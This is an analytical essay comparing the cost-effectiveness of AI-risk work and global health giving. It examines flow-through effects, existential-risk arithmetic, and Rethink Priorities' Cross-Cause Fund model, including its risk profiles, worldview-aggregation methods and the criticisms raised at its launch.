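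AI makes it less likely that saving lives now will have a lasting effect on population size. Alexandrie and Eden note that machine labour could grow until energy or land limits it, and that cloning or copying minds onto computers could change how populations grow. If most future minds are digital, their number will depend on energy and hardware, and hardly at all on how many children survived malaria in the 2020s. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few decades should expect saving lives now to affect population size for only a generation or two. That person also has the strongest reasons to worry about AI risk, so counting descendants may do little to change how they rank the two causes.

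The value of the future may also depend on something other than the number of people. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents humanity's value over time as a curve and the value of the whole future as the area under it. Extinction removes all the area after it, whatever determines the curve's height. Saving lives raises the curve in proportion only if value grows in proportion to population. If what matters most is knowledge, art or how justly people live together, a population 0.0024% larger may make almost no difference. If each 1% increase in population made the future only 0.1% better, R for a permanent effect would be 41.

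### Side effects on civilisation

An older argument for global health doesn't require the population to stay larger. GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013) proposes that healthier and richer people can better solve other problems, which helps still more people do the same. It notes that quality of life has improved in nearly every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that the indirect benefits of buying nets could conceivably be larger than the direct ones. It also predicts that faster economic development will make global catastrophes less likely, for instance through cleaner energy and closer trade between countries that might otherwise fight.

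If global health reduces existential risk at all, the effect on R is dramatic. The table shows R at the middle estimate for different side effects of spending $1 billion on global health:

| Fall in existential risk from $1 billion of global health | R with 10¹⁴ future lives | R with 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500 trillion |
| One in a billion | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| One in 10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
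| One in a million | 100 | 100 |

AI work lowers existential risk by one in 10,000 for the same money. When the future is large enough, only the two effects on risk matter, and R is AI work's effect divided by global health's. Global health could easily have a small side effect on risk. If everyone alive contributed equally to lowering existential risk by one percentage point, 200,000 extra people would lower it by about one in four million, which puts R near 400.

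Brian Tomasik used this kind of reasoning against claims that work on the far future is 10³⁰ times as important as work on present problems. Everything people do now may affect the far future, he argued, so it would take "razor-thin exactness" for two projects to differ in importance by that much. He expects most serious charities to differ by a factor of 10 to 100 at most. People also move between causes. If 5% of the people one cause attracts later work on a second, recruiting for the first is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the second, though people may also move the other way.

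*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply to Tomasik, models total impact as direct impact multiplied by side effects. A charity with 1,000 times the direct impact then has 1,000 times the total impact on average, as long as side effects are equally large in proportion to direct impact. That assumption seems reasonable for two malaria charities, but it suits a comparison of AI work with bed nets badly, because protecting the future is the main purpose of AI work and only a by-product of nets.

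The founders of this argument also overstated it at times. In the comments on GiveWell's post, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky imagined a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives by solving an easy problem, against a 0.1% chance of saving a million by solving a hard one. Each person saved has a 1% chance of trying to solve the other problem, with the same odds of success. If the easy problem is solved, the 1,000 survivors together have about a 1% chance of solving the hard one. This adds about 1,000 expected lives to the 100 from solving the easy problem itself, for a total of 1,100. The hard problem is worth about 1,000, so the two are nearly equal, but Karnofsky thought the easy one was about ten times better to work on. Nick Beckstead objected that side effects are usually proportional to direct benefits, and Karnofsky agreed that the example applied only to special cases.

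Toby Ord replied to GiveWell that showing side effects are good does not show that they are large. Rich countries are healthier and happier, but wealth may not be the whole cause, and extra income matters less as people get richer. The effects may also fade. One of Chappell's readers thought the measurable benefits of global health shrink towards zero over decades, while Chappell relied on economic models in which growth and population have lasting effects.

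Global health's long-run effects may come too late to influence how the world handles advanced AI. A five-year-old saved in 2026 will not turn 25 until 2046. And if global health only makes progress arrive sooner, it adds little long-run value compared with reducing extinction risk. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate that each year of delay in settling space permanently loses 0.00000002% of the reachable universe. At that rate, lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth as much as starting to settle space half a million years earlier.

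Global health spending could either raise or lower existential risk. GiveWell gave climate change and nuclear war as examples of catastrophic risks, and conceded that the world might be safer if economic development had never happened. Growth pays for safety research, but also for computer chips and the companies building advanced AI. Tomasik doesn't know whether economic growth is good or bad for the far future. If $1 billion of global health spending raised existential risk by even one in a billion, the expected loss with 10²⁴ future lives would far outweigh the 200,000 lives saved, and the spending would do harm on balance. The good and bad effects seem very unlikely to cancel exactly, but nobody has measured either.

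Several of Chappell's readers added that a donor who wants such side effects could probably buy more of them elsewhere, for example by funding work aimed directly at economic growth. Chappell accepted that nets may not be the best way to improve the future, but argued that they are more reliable than projects that will probably fail. Trials show that nets save children's lives, but no trial has measured their effects on the far future, so their reliability for that purpose is hard to establish.

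## What do models that run both causes through several sets of values find?

AI risk and global health are competitive when only present lives count, but AI risk can be thousands of times ahead when future generations count too. A donor who cannot choose between these views needs a way to use both. Rethink Priorities built two models, in 2023 and 2026, that score causes on a common scale.

The 2023 model was part of a series of posts on alternatives to maximising expected value. Rethink Priorities also wanted to test the claim that anyone who does maximise expected value should put existential risk ahead of everything else. A study from the same year by Laura Duffy, a researcher there, distinguished three kinds of risk aversion:

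- wanting above all to prevent the worst states of the world
- wanting to avoid spending money that achieves nothing or does harm
- being wary of actions whose probabilities nobody knows

Different kinds of risk aversion can favour opposite causes. Someone who most wants to prevent the worst outcomes has an extra reason to fund AI safety, because extinction is among them. Someone who wants their own donation to make a difference has a reason not to, because the donation will probably change nothing. The option that did well under nearly all reasonable kinds and levels of risk aversion was campaigning to get hens out of cages, rather than AI safety or global health.

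### How the 2026 model scores a fund

The Cross-Cause Fund uses the 2026 model to decide how to divide its donors' money. The public can run a version with their own values through an online quiz called the Donor Compass.

The model compares funds that make grants, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Frontier AI Fund run by Longview Philanthropy. It also covers a fund against lead poisoning, a nuclear weapons fund, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and three animal welfare funds. For global health, Rethink Priorities estimates years of life saved, years of disability averted and doublings of one person's income for a year. For catastrophic risks it estimates only expected years of life saved. It divides each estimate into six periods and multiplies by two sets of weights:

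score = Σ over outcomes [moral weight × Σ over periods (amount × period weight)]

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this to data from March 2026. The moral weights are 1 for a year of life, 0.8 for a year of disability and 0.3 for an income doubling. GiveWell's life-saving work then scores as follows:

| Years from now | Life-years saved | Period weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
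| 0 to 5 | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5 to 10 | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10 to 20 | 325 | 0.85 | 276.3 |
| 20 to 100 | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100 to 500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Over 500 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The total is about 12,892. (The published total is 12,895, perhaps because of rounding.) Adding disability and income brings GiveWell's score to 20,024.

The amounts are per $1 million spent, so GiveWell saves about 13,000 life-years at $77 each, close to the $83 in the running example. Nine tenths of those life-years fall in the first five years, although a rescued child would live most of them much later. The model apparently counts all of a child's remaining years at the moment of rescue. Spreading 60 years of life across the model's time periods would cut the life-saving score by about a fifth.

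The zeros after 100 years matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* confirms that the model leaves out indirect effects, so GiveWell gets no credit for descendants or for any influence on existential risk. Counting either could greatly reduce AI's lead.

### Scores with future generations counted

The walkthrough scores each fund under two attitudes to risk. "Neutral" uses plain expected value, while "upside-sceptical" gives little or no weight to the most optimistic outcomes. Both columns use the same moral weights and period weights.

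| Fund | Neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead poisoning | 18,689 | 16,994 |

In the neutral column, the AI fund is ahead of GiveWell by about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1. Nearly all of this lead comes from the period beyond 500 years, where the AI fund saves an expected 10³¹ life-years per $1 million. If that money lowers the risk by one in 10 million, as in the middle estimate for the running example, the future must hold about 10³⁸ years of life. This is roughly the size of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's Milky Way scenario, which has 10³⁶ future lives. The objections to such large futures therefore apply to this score.

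AI is still not the top cause here, because biosecurity and nuclear weapons both score ten times higher. When the walkthrough divides $100 million in steps of $10 million, biosecurity gets $60 million and nuclear weapons $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's scenarios, including those that mix several sets of values. But the tenfold gap is weak evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* presents its division of money among catastrophic risks with less confidence than its other recommendations, because that division depends on very uncertain assumptions about how much of the total risk comes from each.

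### Why discounting the best outcomes changes the result

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes several ways of turning a range of possible outcomes into one score:

| Risk profile | Rule |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Take the expected value |
| Upside-sceptical | Sharply reduce the weight of the best 2.5% of outcomes |
| Downside-critical | Count every harm five times |
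| Weighted linear utility | Give large benefits less weight and large harms more, with a choice of strengths |
| Combined | Apply the upside-sceptical and downside-critical rules together |

The upside-sceptical rule arranges the simulated outcomes from worst to best. Everything up to the 97.5th percentile keeps its full weight. Beyond that, an outcome at percentile p has the weight

w = 100^(−(p − 97.5)/1.5),

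which is 1% at the 99th percentile. From the 99.9th percentile the weight is zero. The model then rescales all the weights slightly.

Trials narrow the range of plausible effects for malaria nets, so GiveWell's best outcomes are close to its typical ones and its score falls by only 1%. AI safety work is different. Suppose a grant has a 3.6% chance of having any effect and 30% of effects are harmful, the defaults mentioned earlier for a small AI safety project, and that helpful and harmful effects are equally large. Then 1.1% of outcomes are harmful, 96.4% have no effect and 2.5% are beneficial.

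Almost every benefit is above the 97.5th percentile, where the rule cuts. The cut makes the benefits count as if their probability were about 0.35%, while the harms still count at their full 1.1%. The expected result falls from +1.4% of the size of one effect to about −0.75%. A grant with the same ratio of help to harm but a 10% chance of helping would stay positive, because most of its benefits would be below the cut. Whether the expected result is positive can therefore depend on the threshold, which Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges is a judgement call.

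The published scores also imply that the AI fund's expected benefits only slightly exceed its expected harms. The rule can remove at most all of the benefits and removes none of the harms, so for the fund's score to fall to −2.71 × 10³¹, its expected harms must be at least 2.65 × 10³¹. Its neutral score, benefits minus harms, is only 1.1 × 10³⁰, so expected benefits are at most about 4% larger than expected harms. If helpful and harmful effects were equally large, 49% of effects would be harmful.

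If the harms were 5% larger, the AI fund would score below zero even for a donor with no aversion to risk. If there were no harms, it would score at least 2.8 × 10³¹, more than twice biosecurity's neutral score. How the AI fund ranks against GiveWell and biosecurity therefore depends heavily on how often and how badly safety work backfires, and there is almost no evidence on either.

Both columns of scores count the same life-years with the same weights, so the difference between them is not a change of unit. A donor could switch from one column to the other without changing their mind about whose lives matter. In the ratio R, the weights uᵢ stay the same, and only how the model summarises what a dollar achieves changes.

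Not every kind of risk aversion would have this effect. The model's risk profiles apply to the difference a fund makes. A donor averse to bad outcomes for the world as a whole, whoever causes them, could be more willing than a risk-neutral donor to pay for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, if they expected the work to lower that risk on balance.

### What happens without the far future

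Giving the far future zero weight while keeping a neutral attitude to risk shows the effect of changing only the unit of value. GiveWell's life-saving score stays at 12,892 because it includes no effects after 100 years. The AI fund loses almost all of its score.

Giving any realistic weight above zero to effects beyond 500 years restores AI's lead. At full weight, the AI fund's effects in that period would be worth 1.1 × 10³¹, so a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ is enough for them to match GiveWell's whole score. Nobody can sensibly claim to know whether such a weight is too high or too low, so in practice the donor chooses between ignoring these effects and giving them enough weight to put AI ahead.

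The running example gives a rough idea of what remains at zero. At the middle estimate, $1 million lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by one in 10 million. Suppose the catastrophe would otherwise come now, that the population would have stayed at 8.2 billion, and that the walkthrough's period weights apply up to the cut-off:

| Years of life that count | Weighted life-years from $1 million of AI work | R against GiveWell's 20,024 |
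|---|---|---|
| Those of people alive today | 26,000 | 1.3 |
| Everyone's for the next 100 years | 61,000 | 3.0 |
| Everyone's for the next 500 years | 225,000 | 11 |

The AI figures come from the running example and GiveWell's score from the model. Each R could be ten times larger or smaller across the working range for tractability. Even so, the causes are competitive in the top two rows, and AI risk barely leads in the third. The enormous lead in the neutral column appears only when the count goes beyond 500 years.

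The table also shows that ignoring distant centuries differs from taking the person-affecting view. Someone who ignores everything after 100 years still counts children born in 2050, while the person-affecting view excludes them.

### When a donor is unsure which values are right

Rethink Priorities uses the word *worldview* for a set of moral weights, attitudes to risk and beliefs about the future. A donor who is unsure which worldview to follow gives each one a *credence*, the probability that it is the right one.

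Suppose a donor has $10 million to give away, with 20% credence in the neutral worldview and 80% in the upside-sceptical one. One method splits the money in proportion to credence and gives each share to the fund that scores highest under the corresponding worldview, so GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million.

Another method is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. It averages each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives the next sum of money to the fund with the highest average:

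| Fund | Average score at 20% neutral, 80% upside-sceptical |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell | 19,842 |
| Lead poisoning | 17,333 |
| AI | −2.1 × 10³¹ |

All $10 million now goes to biosecurity. According to the walkthrough, the neutral scores are so large that the 80% credence in the other view makes no practical difference. That is true of biosecurity, which would rank above GiveWell with any neutral credence above about 4.4%, but not of AI, whose sceptical score is negative and 25 times the size of its neutral score. The AI fund comes last, and averaging would rank it above GiveWell only if the donor had more than 96% credence in the neutral view. The worldview with the largest scores, positive or negative, has the most influence on the average.

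Dividing the money by credence avoids this, but it's still a bad compromise according to the sceptical scores, which imply that the $2 million for biosecurity does trillions of trillions of times more harm than the $8 million for GiveWell does good. A donor with 80% credence in those scores should be horrified by that split. If that seems absurd, it may be because the huge negative scores don't express what a sceptical donor believes. Most people who distrust optimistic claims about the far future would distrust the pessimistic ones too, and would treat the effect as unknown or close to zero.

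The right method also depends on what the 80% means. If it is the donor's probability that the optimistic simulations are wrong, someone who maximises expected value would average over that factual uncertainty, and the 20% chance that the simulations are right would still count for a great deal. But if the 80% represents the donor's doubt about whether it is reasonable to gamble on unlikely outcomes at all, averaging the scores already assumes an answer to that question.

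For the fund itself, Rethink Priorities prefers *bargaining* methods, which treat worldviews like delegates negotiating over a budget. The standard version, Nash bargaining, calculates how much each worldview gains compared with what it would get if talks failed, then picks the split where the product of those gains is largest. Multiplying one worldview's scores by a billion multiplies the product by a billion for every split, so the same split still wins. A worldview therefore can't take the whole budget just by having large numbers. The drawback is that the method also ignores large numbers when they are correct.

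### What the fund recommends

The fund's recommendations combine many more worldviews than the walkthrough does, and they include AI. Readers of the May 2026 launch announcement put the share for animal welfare at 46%, and one called it 2.5 times the share for human welfare. Those figures imply about 18% for global health and 36% for catastrophic risks.

The Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund's split doesn't establish that AI risk ranked above global health. About a third of the money is for all catastrophic risks together, including pandemics and nuclear war, so the AI fund's own share must have been smaller. A reader commenting on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* attributed the whole third to AI, calling it a massive unknown, and objected that AI risk should not get twice as much as public health.

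Rethink Priorities has since distributed more than $700,000 in a first round. It revises the recommended percentages as its estimates change, and calculates them for a budget of $200 million. A budget that large spreads the money more widely, because each fund's best opportunities run out as it receives more. Rethink Priorities justifies using this budget by treating each donor as part of one very large donor. Under the model, someone with a single worldview and only $1,000 to give would instead give all of it to the highest-scoring fund.

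Rethink Priorities gives three reasons for not spending everything on AI: many AI projects are speculative, malaria nets help people now, and even slight risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours dividing the money. An expected value estimate should already account for how speculative a project is. Helping people now is a reason for someone who gives less weight to later benefits. The strongest reason to divide the money is uncertainty about values, combined with a method that stops one worldview from taking the whole budget.

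### What has changed since the launch

The current model separates several judgements that the May version combined:

| Part of the model | May 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Later effects | One discount for each period | Separate wash-out and cluelessness factors for each period |
| Years of life | All in one category | Years saved are separate from years "enabled", which people born later will live |
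| Distrust of extreme estimates | Part of the risk profile | A separate setting |
| How AI changes the value of other work | One percentage cut for every fund outside AI | A multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 |
| Methods of combining worldviews | Nine | Six |

*Wash-out* is the possibility that a fund's effects fade or that the future is smaller than assumed. A donor might think, for example, that malaria nets will have little influence in 300 years. *Cluelessness* is the possibility that guesses about whether distant effects are good or bad are arbitrary, as when nobody can tell whether a larger population in 300 years would be good. Rethink Priorities allows a worldview to leave out distant effects in that case. Both factors run from 0 to 1.

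The separate category for years enabled is the most useful change for comparing units. A donor can now take the person-affecting view by giving those years no weight. In May, the only way to exclude future people was to ignore whole time periods, which wrongly counted babies born next year and could discard the later years of people alive today. Duffy said after the launch that the period discounts did not separate cluelessness from person-affecting views very well.

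The new factors don't make the model much less sensitive to the far future. Reducing the weight on the period beyond 500 years from 0.1 to 0.001 would still leave the AI fund ahead of GiveWell by more than 10²³ to 1 in the neutral column. The ranking changes only if that weight is zero or extremely close to zero.

### Criticisms and replies

Rethink Priorities answers concerns about this sensitivity by pointing to the worldviews that ignore the far future. At the launch, five of the 14 worldviews gave no weight to anything after 100 years, and together they held 30% of the total credence. This prevents far-future effects from determining the whole budget, but the result then depends heavily on the 30%, which is also a judgement.

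The large scores also depend on the assumption that existential risk will later fall. Duffy explained that the model mostly adopts this "time of perils" view, partly because it makes the calculations manageable. Many people who work on catastrophic risks also hold this view, and Duffy wanted them to find the treatment of their field fair. Duffy called it a weakness that the model leaves out futures in which the risk stays constant or keeps rising and falling, and suggested discounting estimated effects more heavily the further in the future they occur.

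This is a serious omission. In the running example, AI risk's lead was about 80 to 1 at the middle estimate with a permanent risk of 10% per century. Including such futures would hardly lower the neutral average if the safer ones kept a reasonable probability, but donors would see how much of the score comes from one view of history.

The inputs for AI are also weak. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a 2025 online discussion, Michael Dickens argued that nobody can estimate how much a grant reduces extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates are possible, but people would disagree widely about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. The Cross-Cause Fund's later AI estimate, in which benefits and harms nearly cancel out, is a good example of the problem.

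A different AI input attracted more attention at the launch. The model cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI kills everyone or makes that work irrelevant. When asked, Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, said he based the figure on his own judgement and on informal answers from several people, including some at AI companies. He hoped to replace it with an estimate from a formal survey.

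Davis added that raising the cut to 90% would not give AI much more money, and the March scores suggest why. For a sceptical donor, a tenth of GiveWell's score is still positive, while the AI fund's score is far below zero. For a neutral donor, a 90% cut lowers biosecurity's score from 1.12 × 10³¹ to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still very slightly above AI's. The 40% cut was badly supported, but it probably didn't affect the ranking much. The estimate of how often AI work backfires matters far more and received less scrutiny.

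Users also had trouble with the quiz. One was baffled by its question about how much priority to give AI. An answer of 0% could seem to mean that AI risk doesn't matter, but it actually meant making no cut to other causes. The same user couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean. Anyone who misread the question would have received a recommendation based on values they don't hold.

Another reader used an AI model to classify the researchers' earlier work and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. The reader argued that such leanings could affect the result of a model with perhaps hundreds of judgement calls, even if everyone did excellent work.

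Davis replied that the listed researchers were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. Global health specialists had also commented on the assumptions. He said he didn't consider any organisation in the field, including his own, unbiased on this question, and asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong.

Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, all of which run funds it recommends, and that it has done paid research for GiveWell. It says it plays no direct role in these organisations' grantmaking decisions and analyses each fund's cost-effectiveness independently, though the model relies partly on information from the funds.

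Davis is right that a background is not an error, and publishing the inputs lets others look for errors. But while outsiders can check the price of a malaria net against evidence, they can only offer a different guess for the chance that an AI grant does harm. A sensitivity analysis would at least show which guesses decide the result. Rethink Priorities promised one at the launch and is still preparing it. A second model built by another group would help more, because the two groups could compare their assumptions. Davis has said he wishes there were one.
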